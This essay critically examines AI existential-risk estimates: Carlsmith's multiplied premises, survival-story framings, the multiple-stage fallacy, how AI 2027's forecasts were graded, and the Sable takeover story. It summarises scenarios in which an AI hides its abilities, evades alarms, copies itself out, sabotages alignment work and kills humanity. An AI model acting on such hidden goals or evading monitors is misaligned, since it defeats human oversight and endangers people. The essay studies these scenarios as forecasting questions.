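- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
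- *Alignment*: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- *Oversight*: some systems do have that goal, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Each story has its own difficulty. Technical progress in AI has to plateau despite the money and talent going into it. A ban requires countries and companies to leave a race that each would like to win. AI systems have to stay aligned even while competing with people for scarce resources. Oversight has to keep working for the few thousand years that Cappelen and colleagues consider, and small risks add up over that time. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing each year, it would have about an 86% chance of failing at least once in 2,000 years.

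Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Write T, C, A and O for the success of the four stories in the order above, ¬ for "not", and a vertical bar for "given". The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities, known as the chain rule, then gives:

P(doom) = P(¬T) × P(¬C | ¬T) × P(¬A | ¬T, ¬C) × P(¬O | ¬T, ¬C, ¬A)

The formula holds even if the four depend on one another. Cappelen and colleagues compare it to tossing up to four weighted coins. Humanity survives at the first head and tosses the next coin only after a tail.

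If each of the four stories has a 0.5 chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, or about 6%. If each has a 0.9 chance of failing, it is 0.9⁴ = 0.6561, or about 66%. If each has a 0.1 chance, it is 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, or 0.01%. A pessimist who uses 0.9 therefore thinks doom 6,561 times likelier than an optimist who uses 0.1 does. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply this ratio to survival, writing that the optimist thinks survival 6,561 times likelier than the pessimist does. Their chances of survival are 99.99% and 34%, which differ by a factor of about three.

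The paper concludes that the risk is at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI, and must be more than 75% confident in alignment or oversight to keep the total risk below 5%. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that this much confidence is unreasonable. That depends on how serious the difficulties are, which nobody has measured.

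The 6% from four even chances does not confirm Carlsmith's 5%, because the first figure covers thousands of years and the second runs only to 2070. Cappelen and colleagues also treat a future as a failure to survive if people live on but can no longer make meaningful choices.

### Steps to doom or steps to survival

In principle, an analyst can list either the premises that lead to catastrophe or the ways of avoiding it and get the same result. Carlsmith's appendix turns the six premises into six ways of avoiding catastrophe, with chances of 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%. Each is 100% minus the original figure, and the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is still 95%.

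The choice of list affects the estimate because people don't check that their probabilities of doom and survival add up to 100%. Imagine a sceptic who gives any speculative claim about the future a 10% chance. If the sceptic sees a list of four steps that doom requires, they multiply the four 10% chances together and get a 0.01% chance of doom. If they see four survival stories instead, with no new evidence, they find each story just as speculative, give each a 90% chance of failing, and get a 66% chance of doom.

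Cappelen and colleagues prefer survival stories partly for this reason. They say the list puts the burden of proof on people who doubt the risk, who must now explain how humanity will survive instead of finding flaws in stories of destruction. Survival stories are speculative too, but moving the burden of proof only changes which claims people doubt and doesn't provide evidence about any of them.

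A third way to set up the calculation is to multiply the probabilities of the things that must go right for survival. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that anyone who lists the requirements for doom should also list the requirements for survival. If each list has three requirements at 50% each, the first gives a 12.5% chance of doom, while the second gives a 12.5% chance of survival and so an 87.5% chance of doom. Soares also gave the three premises in a shorter version of the argument probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Carlsmith had given them 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%.

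Carlsmith replied that humanity could survive without meeting every requirement on such a list. For instance, a mediocre research community might still solve the alignment problem if it turned out to be easy. He added that some outcomes do require many things to happen. Being hit by lightning while a shark is eating you, just after you have won the lottery, requires all three events, so it is unlikely however it is framed. The analyst therefore has to find out which steps are causally necessary.

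### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares at MIRI, thinks the method itself is unsound. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki entry on his objection, illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures then implied at most a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance at 75%.

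The objection to multiplying the probabilities of stages has three parts. First, forecasters forget to condition each stage on the earlier ones, or adjust too little when they do. A candidate who has won the early contests is stronger than anyone thought, but this is hard to imagine fully beforehand. Second, forecasters overlook other routes and so treat optional stages as required. One forecast of Trump's nomination counted a convention fight as the sixth stage, but he won enough delegates to avoid it. Third, people favour middling probabilities, so a longer list produces a smaller answer, and a motivated sceptic can always add another stage. At 50% a stage, three stages give 12.5%, six give 1.6% and ten give 0.1%.

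The superforecasters' estimates provide a rough test of this objection. Their six medians multiply to about 0.2%, but when they estimated the whole argument directly they gave 1%, five times higher, as the objection would predict. The test is rough because each median can come from a different person, so the product of the medians need not match the product of any one person's estimates.

Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defended the method after Yudkowsky called one of his estimates ridiculous. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people for later revival, would work by multiplying the probabilities of the steps involved. He pointed out that he had conditioned each step on the ones before it and knew of no other plausible way for cryonics to work. He had also wanted it to work, so he had no motive to pad the list of steps. He observed that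 businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of people who complete each step towards a purchase, and that their estimates are much better than if they guessed the total.

The business example supports multiplying probabilities that somebody has measured, which is a narrower conclusion than Kaufman wanted. A company can count the customers who drop out at each step and correct its figures the next month. The example gives little support for multiplying six guesses about events that will happen at most once.

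Leaving an argument unsplit can also lead to error. Carlsmith notes that compressing an argument into one or two premises can hide how much has to happen, and the students who rated an earthquake and flood as more likely than a flood made an error of that kind. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite problem, in which listing many routes to an outcome can make it seem too likely. An analyst who lists ten independent routes to disaster and gives each only a 10% chance has implied about a 65% chance of disaster.

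The dispute continued recently when a philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog listed five ways we might avoid disaster and gave each a probability. We might never build superintelligence (10%), ordinary training might make it safe (70%), better methods might make it safe (70%), a near miss might lead us to shut it down (60%), or it might be unable to defeat us (20%). Multiplying the chances that each fails gives a 2.6% chance of disaster. The blogger knew of the fallacy and replied that each figure assumed the earlier escapes had failed.

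Max Harms, another MIRI researcher, answers that calling a probability conditional doesn't make it conditional. Someone might give humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years because 99% sounds reasonable for a distant year. That implies a 63% chance of extinction within the century. But people who had lived beside superintelligence for 67 years would have learned a lot about whether it was safe, so 99% would probably be far too low for the 68th year.

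The same test applies to the blogger's list. If ordinary training has failed to make the systems safe, the problem is harder than the blogger expected, and that should lower confidence in better methods too. Lowering that confidence from 70% to 40% doubles the total, to 5.2%.

### Layers that fail together

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, works through a similar dependence in the four survival stories. The best way to oversee very powerful AI may be to use other AI, which only helps if people can align the AI that does the overseeing. Grossi therefore divides oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't. Someone who knows nothing might give oversight a 50% chance and split it equally between the two kinds. Once alignment has failed, the first kind is gone and only 25% remains. Oversight now fails with a chance of 75%, and the probability of doom rises from 6.25%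 to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.4%. (Grossi describes this as an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%.)

Grossi then adds a third kind of oversight, a complete ban on the research. If the ban has also failed, only a third of the original 50% is left, and the probability of doom rises to 10.4%.

The chain rule's last factor was always the chance that oversight fails given that alignment has failed, so the error came from the person who wrote 0.5 without thinking about what that condition meant. But Grossi's replacement figures rest on the principle of indifference, which gives equal chances to possibilities when nothing is known to favour one of them, so they depend on how many possibilities somebody lists. Splitting oversight in two leaves 25%, and splitting it in three leaves 17%. Listing moderate takeoff twice on the map of AI futures raised its share in the same way.

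Grossi accepts that the principle is controversial and shows that it works badly when there may be survival stories nobody has thought of. Adding a single catch-all story with a 50% chance of success halves the probability of doom, from 6.25% to 3.1%. If the catch-all contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the probability falls to 0.4%. So a person who knows nothing about any of the stories can arrive at 0.4% or 10.4%, depending only on how the list divides them.

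Some dependence between premises is harder to include in the formula. After a serious accident, governments might try to ban advanced AI, and research funding would disappear. If powerful AI arrived anyway, perhaps by improving itself, the methods for overseeing it would be out of date. Grossi suggests that nuclear accidents similarly discouraged research that might have produced safer reactors. In the formula, "the ban fails" covers both a world that tried to ban AI and one that never did, although oversight may be much less likely to work after an attempted ban.

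### Whether guesses should guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think these problems make the numbers unfit for public decisions. Their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that such estimates rest on personal judgement, because no past cases resemble human extinction by AI and there is no well-tested theory to calculate from. Putting a number on that judgement makes it look more exact than it is. A good forecasting record doesn't make the estimate reliable, because nobody can measure skill at predicting events that almost never happen. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

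Carlsmith would agree with much of this. He asks readers to hold the numbers very lightly, and gives them because a phrase like "significant risk" hides disagreement. He also argues that people bet on the future through their actions even when they refuse to forecast it, and the essay's position has to answer this. A government that ignores the risk is acting as if it were small. Still, a range of 1% to 40% from a single careful analyst gives a government little help in choosing a policy, unless the same policy suits both ends. Formal expert elicitation can record such ranges, but it can't narrow them without data.

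*Science and speculation* (Cotra, May 2026) takes a position between the two. Ajeya Cotra, who works with the AI evaluation group METR, strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the size of the danger but sympathises with their standard for policy. She compares science to a court. Courts exclude even informative rumours about a defendant, because rules that admitted rumours would do more harm than good. Science is slow to accept claims for similar reasons. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human emissions of carbon dioxide would warm the planet, about eighty years before scientists reached anything like a consensus.

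On this view, a speculative claim can be correct, and society can still be right to treat it differently from an established one. Cotra fears that if governments demanded less scientific evidence, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI well. The example of Arrhenius shows that calling a claim speculative is different from calling it false. It doesn't show that speculation is usually right, since people remember him because he was right.

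Cotra also thinks these cautious standards could get us killed, because AI changes faster than scientists can study it. In 2025 METR published a randomised trial in which AI tools from early that year made experienced programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, the experiment no longer worked, because participants dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on rather than risk having to do their usual work without AI.

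People once debated whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet and let them run without supervision, and Cotra notes that all of this has happened. That is strong evidence for Carlsmith's second premise and for part of the first. If both were certain and the other four figures stayed the same, the product would rise from 5.1% to 9.9%. Cotra also counts thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards. These are relevant to the third and fourth premises, though none has caused close to a trillion dollars of damage. The estimates for the fifth premise, on which Carlsmith and the superforecasters differ by a factor of eight, are still based entirely on judgement.

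## AI 2027, a scenario with dates

Carlsmith's argument has a single deadline, 2070. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a similar story but dates almost every step, most of them within three years. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, and Scott Alexander is a blogger. They published the scenario in April 2025, and nearly a million people visited its website in the first few weeks. The authors and several outsiders have since compared its predictions with what happened.

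### The chain and its supports

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Five accompanying research supplements cover timelines, takeoff (the step from automated research to superintelligence), computing power, AI goals and security.

| Link | When | Supporting material |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents learn to write software better than the best engineers | Mid-2025 to March 2027 | Timelines and computing power supplements |
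| The agents speed up AI research | Late 2025 onwards | Takeoff supplement |
| Faster research produces superintelligence | During 2027 | Takeoff supplement |
| The systems acquire goals that their makers did not intend and detect only late and inconclusively | During 2027 | AI goals supplement |
| The race with China discourages a halt | During 2027 | Security supplement, war games |
| The AI takes over, or the company slows down in time | After the story splits | No supplement of its own |

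In the scenario, the AI agents of 2025 are unreliable assistants that do tasks such as ordering food. By March 2027 the fictional company OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Researchers can't tell whether their models are honest or have only learned to be honest about things the researchers check. In autumn 2027 they find circumstantial evidence that their most advanced model has goals of its own and is sabotaging their alignment work, and a memo about it leaks. The scenario has two endings, depending on how the company responds. In one, it races on, and the AI eventually kills everyone to make room for solar panels and data centres. In the other, it slows down and humanity survives.

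Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. They wrote the race ending first and added the slowdown ending because they wanted a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

A writer who works forward like this, asking at each step what is most likely to happen next, will tend to produce a story that is too fast, because delays can be much longer than the most likely delay but not much shorter. Suppose each of four steps has a 40% chance of taking 3 months, a 30% chance of taking 6 and a 30% chance of taking 12. Each step is most likely to take 3 months, so the story takes a year. But the average is 6.6 months a step, or more than two years for all four, and the chance that every step takes 3 months is under 3%.

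The authors knew their scenario was fast. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. One of them, replying to a sceptic's rival list, *My AI Predictions for 2027*, called the scenario roughly an 80th-percentile prediction for speed.

### The model behind the dates

AI 2027 supports the first link in its chain with a computer simulation of when a superhuman coder would arrive. In mid-2025, a pseudonymous computational physicist reviewed the simulation's code and accompanying text and found faults in its curves, inputs and description.

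The simpler of the model's two methods uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system can complete with a given success rate, here 80%. In early 2025 the horizon was about 15 minutes. The forecasters assumed it would keep growing until it reached the level of a superhuman coder, a horizon that Eli Lifland put at ten years and Nikola Jurkovic at a month and a half. They gave about a 40% probability to steady doubling, with a central estimate of 4.5 months per doubling, and another 40% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last.

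The choice of curve makes a large difference. If a year has 2,000 working hours, growing from 15 minutes to ten years takes about 16 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, that is about 73 months. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the one before, the time for *n* doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

which gives about 37 months. However large *n* becomes, the total never exceeds 45 months, so the curve reaches any threshold at all within four years. If the starting horizon were 15 billionths of a second instead of 15 minutes, the curve would reach ten years only eight months later. When another reader made that change in the full simulation, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026.

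The physicist found little argument for this particular curve. The simulation drew most of its inputs from ranges but fixed the 10% at a single value, even though it was one of the most important inputs. It also added a speed-up from AI's help with research to every curve, including the supposedly steady one. When the physicist extended that speed-up back in time, it implied that AI progress in early 2025 was about two thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's help was 3% to 30%.

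The authors preferred their second method, which began with RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. The text described fitting a curve to past scores to predict when AI would match the best human, which gave a range from early 2026 to early 2027. The code instead used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves, which Lifland said the fit had informed. Lifland's own range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. A graph on the scenario's website, which Alexander had described as its prediction, also did not come from the simulation.

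The physicist also drew six curves for METR's data, each with some argument behind it. Five of them reach a superhuman coder, at dates ranging from less than a year away to about ten years away, and the sixth never does. Combining those five with the two published endings gives ten stories, and the curve that stalls gives an eleventh. Varying the links in the middle would give more.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid the critic $500 for finding mistakes and promised corrections. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and challenged others to build a better model. They first wrote that the criticism would not move their median much, then edited this to say it might. Lifland's updated model, already online, had a median of 2030, about two years later than before. The AI Futures Project published a much revised model in December 2025.

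The physicist argued that the data are compatible with next year, the 2030s and never, which can be shown without making another forecast. The challenge to build a better model would have been a fair reply if the physicist had offered a rival date.

### A foundation or a rough check

How much these faults damage the scenario depends on how much it relied on the model. One commentator said the model only vaguely informed the scenario, like a quick calculation in a blog post to check that an idea isn't crazy. Kokotajlo called this somewhat accurate but thought it undersold the work. He reconstructed the history with Lifland.

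Kokotajlo and his colleagues had written the story and the supplements side by side for months. The 2027 date came from Kokotajlo's median for AGI at the time, which drew partly on a crude early version of the model. Later modelling and new evidence moved that median to 2028. They left the story alone because rewriting it would have taken a lot of time and changed few of its implications. Kokotajlo says they would have rewritten it if the model had made 2027 look implausible.

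So the model served mainly as a lenient check. Because it put about 40% of its probability on a curve that reaches any threshold within four years, it was unlikely to make an early date look implausible.

The authors put another supplement, the computing power forecast, directly into the story. The security supplement confirmed that the theft of OpenBrain's model was likely and shaped some of the cyberattacks. An early version of the AI goals supplement led the authors to make instrumentally convergent goals, such as power, the ultimate goals of their AI systems. The link from training to hidden goals therefore relies on a claim close to the one that Thorstad says nobody has established in a strong enough form.

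### The authors mark their own work

By early 2026 the chapters set in 2025 could be compared with events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated how fast progress had been relative to each numerical prediction. They concluded that progress was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

That figure depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions by category before combining them and got results from 58% to 66%. Without the grouping, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. Their preference for the lower figures is sensible, because the main uncertainty is what AI can do with a given amount of computing power.

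The results varied a great deal from one measure to another.

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

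The time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation run that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, and this comparison is the better test of the model. It grew at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the faulty graph that the authors originally shared, a comparison that better tests what readers saw in 2025.

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on pace. Consumer agents had appeared but struggled to find users, while coding agents had started to change programmers' work. AI helped less with the rest of AI research than the scenario suggested. The scenario also predicted no unprompted incidents in 2025 as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. Lifland and Kokotajlo listed the "MechaHitler" episode as a possible counterexample, though users were partly responsible for the chatbot's behaviour.

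Some passages were easy to get right because they described existing practice. As AI 2027 acknowledges, its account of how companies train a model to follow a written specification was already true when the scenario came out. This matters for the later chapters because the passage sets up the story's hidden goals.

### Other markers

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an earlier outside review, found that events in autumn 2025 were about one month behind the scenario. It also noted that the predictions it checked were the easiest ones to verify.

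In spring 2026 a consultant in Hamburg published the results of a year spent tracking 53 predictions from AI 2027. Fourteen were confirmed, three were ahead of schedule and ten were on track, which together make up 51% of the total. Four were behind, 13 were only starting to emerge and nine could not yet be tested. Without those nine, the share confirmed, ahead or on track is 61%. The tracker has no connection with the authors, but it uses their grading as one of its reference points, so the two assessments aren't wholly independent.

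The consultant noticed that many capabilities arrived later than predicted, while several security and political developments came earlier. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. The tracker matched this to abilities that the scenario gave to a model in early 2027.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) made the same comparison. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had contributed to the original timelines forecast and predicted later dates than any other contributor. Its reviewer found an unnerving number of parallels with the story and moved the company's forecast for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031.

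Some parallels are close. In the story, a model becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code, and Anthropic described Mythos Preview's abilities in much the same way. Other parallels are looser. The scenario has the authorities pushing out individual "AI safety sympathizers" in 2027. In February 2026, the US Defense Secretary designated Anthropic, an entire company, a supply chain risk, and a judge later blocked the order. A lenient reader could count this as an early success, while a stricter one could count it as a different event. The reviewer admits that a story's accuracy is hard to evaluate, since nobody can measure how many of its details were right or how close they came. The modest change of one year seems about right for evidence of this kind.

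In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded their predictions again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They estimated that actual progress was roughly 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted, depending on which measures they used and how they averaged them. They had removed some of the older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the rise from 65% doesn't come only from faster progress.

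Lifland and colleagues made their largest numerical error in predicting how prominent AI would be in a public survey. They also judged the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", to be less accurate. In the scenario China merges its AI projects, but it had apparently not done so, and they doubted that the leading American companies had reached the level of security described. Both predictions belong to the part of the causal chain about the race, which had much less modelling behind it than the part about coding.

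### Evidence on AI that speeds up AI research

The scenario depends most on the link between capable coding agents and faster AI research. Without that link, there is no reason to expect superintelligence within months of automated coding. For the first year and a half, the gradings were based on little direct evidence about it. The February review rated AI's effect on research as behind pace, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how large the effect was at the start.

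In November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. As Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains, METR estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, which help build better ones still.)

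In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They all now expect an AI system that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

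This means the link has been observed, not just assumed, though only at one company and with a wide margin of error. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80%, because Anthropic redacted it. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details would show competitors how to go faster. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

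By contrast, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google, that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could handle with 80% success in OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly than the scenario's curve. Naam's finding and METR's could both be right, because METR's estimate covers progress on tasks that are easy to measure, and everyday work contains many that aren't.

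A doubling of pace also doesn't show what happens once AI does all the research. Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, calls this one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking. In *My AI Opinions*, he writes that self-improvement could fizzle out for lack of computing power or "go vertical". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the evidence points to shorter timelines, but still puts the probability of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

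The November estimate also shows a weakness in grading a scenario by a single pace. The authors check whether events are roughly on track, estimate their pace relative to the story, and stretch or shrink the remaining dates to match. Using 65% of the story's pace, the February review put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. But if AI speeds up its own development, the pace in 2025 is a poor guide to the pace in 2027. By November, the part of the story that drives the rest was ahead of schedule, while some other parts were behind.

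In January, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers, was late 2029. By April it was mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cited faster growth in the time horizon. Kokotajlo had also cut the time horizon required for the milestone from three years to one, after a new model impressed him. By August, Lifland and colleagues gave his median as November 2027. Forecasters should respond to evidence, but a shift of two years in seven months shows how weakly the earlier data constrained the date.

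### How far accurate early chapters support the later ones

Suppose that in April 2025 someone gave the scenario's early chapters a 30% chance of coming roughly true, and the takeover a 10% chance if they did. That gave the whole story a 3% chance. If the early chapters come true, the story's chance rises to 10%, which is a good reason to take it more seriously. But the 10% for the takeover is still the original guess, and it should change only if the early events are also evidence about what makes a takeover likely.

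Some assumptions do connect the early chapters to later ones. The growth of coding ability affects both the agents of 2025 and the automated researchers of 2027, so evidence of rapid growth supports both. It also counts against rival forecasts of slower progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated it, and AI experts had somewhat underestimated it. The numerical predictions in *AI 2027* for 2025 were mostly too fast, but its authors had good reason to expect rapid progress.

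Accurate predictions of revenue, benchmark scores and coding agents for 2025 aren't evidence about whether AI will develop hidden goals. Someone who believes that training gives advanced AI a lasting desire for power could have made the same predictions as someone who believes it produces obedient systems. The predictions aren't evidence about the race either, because a company's revenue doesn't show whether its directors would halt a dangerous project while a Chinese rival was catching up.

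Some of the scenario's remaining predictions can be checked as their dates pass, but the hidden goals will stay hard to check. Even in the scenario, researchers find only circumstantial evidence of their most advanced system's goals. If 2027 passes without any such discovery, that alone won't show whether real systems had no hidden goals or had concealed them. Evidence on this link has to come from elsewhere, such as experiments designed to expose hidden goals or real incidents like the break-ins by AI agents in 2026.

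## The takeover story in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by the MIRI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes in detail how an AI takes over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect the future to follow this story, and they ask readers not to grade it as they can grade the dated predictions of Kokotajlo and colleagues. They claim that nearly every route from superintelligent AI ends in human extinction, so refuting one route would do little to weaken their argument.

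### Sable and its variations

Three chapters follow Sable, a new model at a fictional company called Galvanic. Galvanic gives it a set of mathematics problems and lets it think for 16 hours on 200,000 chips. Sable reasons in long lists of numbers instead of words, and develops ways of thinking that Galvanic's alarms don't recognise. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but doesn't, to avoid attention. Kraus (2025) summarises the rest in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal and security site Lawfare. Sable steals a copy of itself, runs it unmonitored, gets into biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Then it makes itself superintelligent, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, and covers the Earth with power plants.

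AI in Context retold the story in a 40-minute video and listed eight main changes in a document comparing the two versions. In the video, Sable reasons in words, runs as many separate copies instead of one large mind, and retrains itself directly. A writer who could make or omit each change independently would have 2⁸ = 256 versions with the same ending, because the changes don't affect Sable's goals or whether anyone can stop it.

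### Why refuting one route changes little

In *Why did you pick this setup?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose this story because it was plausible and easy to write. They can't predict the order of technical breakthroughs, any more than they can predict the exact weather a month from now. They suggest three other openings. A breakthrough in memory or learning could produce a much more general AI. Progress could stall for years until researchers found a better algorithm. Or AI could spread gradually through the economy, without a breakthrough, until one day the systems could push humanity aside if they tried.

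Yudkowsky and Soares believe some details of the story more than others. Their best guess is that one AI will pull ahead of the rest, but *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* explains that a group of AIs would do just as well. According to *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they deliberately made the takeover slow because a faster one would have seemed less believable.

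This defence is serious. A beginner playing the chess program Stockfish can predict that they will lose without being able to predict its moves. Even if an expert proved that Stockfish would never play one particular winning sequence of moves, the beginner should still expect to lose.

Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a superintelligence will both have a reason to remove humanity and be impossible to correct. If so, suppose it has ten independent routes to success, each with a 30% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, which makes the total risk 48.6%. Completely refuting one route lowers the total to 48.0%, while halving the 50% lowers it to 24%.

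The calculation assumes that the routes are independent, but they may not be. If all ten require the AI to work undetected for months, a good monitoring system could block them all. The chess player also has a record of thousands of games that people have lost to Stockfish, but there is no record of superintelligences attempting takeovers. Yudkowsky and Soares think a hundred stories might be more convincing than one. But if the writers all start from the same assumptions about what AI will want, their stories will end the same way whether or not those assumptions are true.

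Yudkowsky and Soares invite doubters to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well. They find that such stories usually make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. They also say that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, not on the story. Those arguments concern three causal links that every route to takeover shares.

### What every route needs

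*Training gives AI goals that nobody chose.* Developers don't write a language model's behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until the model performs well, and they can't read its aims from the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who survived and had children, but produced people who crave ice cream and use birth control. They expect an AI trained to be helpful to develop equally unexpected goals, which will show once it has new options.

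*Those goals conflict with human survival.* In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the AI would most likely consume the Earth's resources for some purpose of its own. It wouldn't have to hate anyone to do this. Good behaviour today doesn't reassure them. They argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, because many different goals could produce the same behaviour.

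*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that most of the goals an AI could end up with would turn out badly for people. This is a count of possibilities, like the 15 million combinations on the map of AI futures. It would give a probability if training picked goals at random, but training favours some goals over others, and nobody knows by how much.

While AI is too weak to defeat humanity, developers can observe its failures and fix them. Once it is strong enough, a failure kills them, so they can't fix it. *A Closer Look at Before and After* illustrates the problem with a plan to make a colleague called Bob dictator of the country. Bob is first made mock dictator of a town, and he behaves well. But the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the job, so the trial doesn't show what he would do with an army. Developers could trick a weak AI into thinking it had real power, but they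 would learn only about AIs weak enough to fall for the trick.

### The reply from Mechanize

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, dispute the evidence for all of this. They run Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to enable the automation of all valuable work in the economy, and they would lose a lot of money if governments adopted the book's proposal to halt work on superintelligence. When a reader pointed this out in a comment on a forum copy of the essay, one of the three replied that they held their core views before the company existed. Another reader noted that Yudkowsky and Soares are paid by an organisation that warns about AI. Since both sides have a motive, their arguments have to be judged on their merits.

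Barnett and colleagues reject the comparison between training and evolution. Evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns during life. Training adjusts every connection in a neural network, so it is more like a brain learning than a species evolving. A child who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will predictably think so too.

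One forum reader answered that developers influence those connections only through a simple score and a standard update rule, both of which would easily fit into DNA. S.K., who posted a line-by-line reply to the essay, objected that the example fails for extramarital sex. The objection is fair, because upbringing predicts what people will condemn better than what they will do when tempted, and Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about behavior. Still, the evolution analogy shows only that a selection process can produce unintended goals, not how often AI training will.

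Carlsmith doubts the first link for a different reason. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he notes that language models first learn from a vast amount of human writing, which may give them quite human ideas of honesty and harm. He also argues that strange goals needn't be fatal, because developers mainly need AI that follows instructions safely, which leaves more room for flaws than AI that uses great power to pursue its own long-term aims.

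Barnett and colleagues also say that the book ignores how models behave. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training, and they rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model will sound friendly after training whatever its goals are. Barnett and colleagues think this reasoning could make anyone look sinister. By the same logic, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

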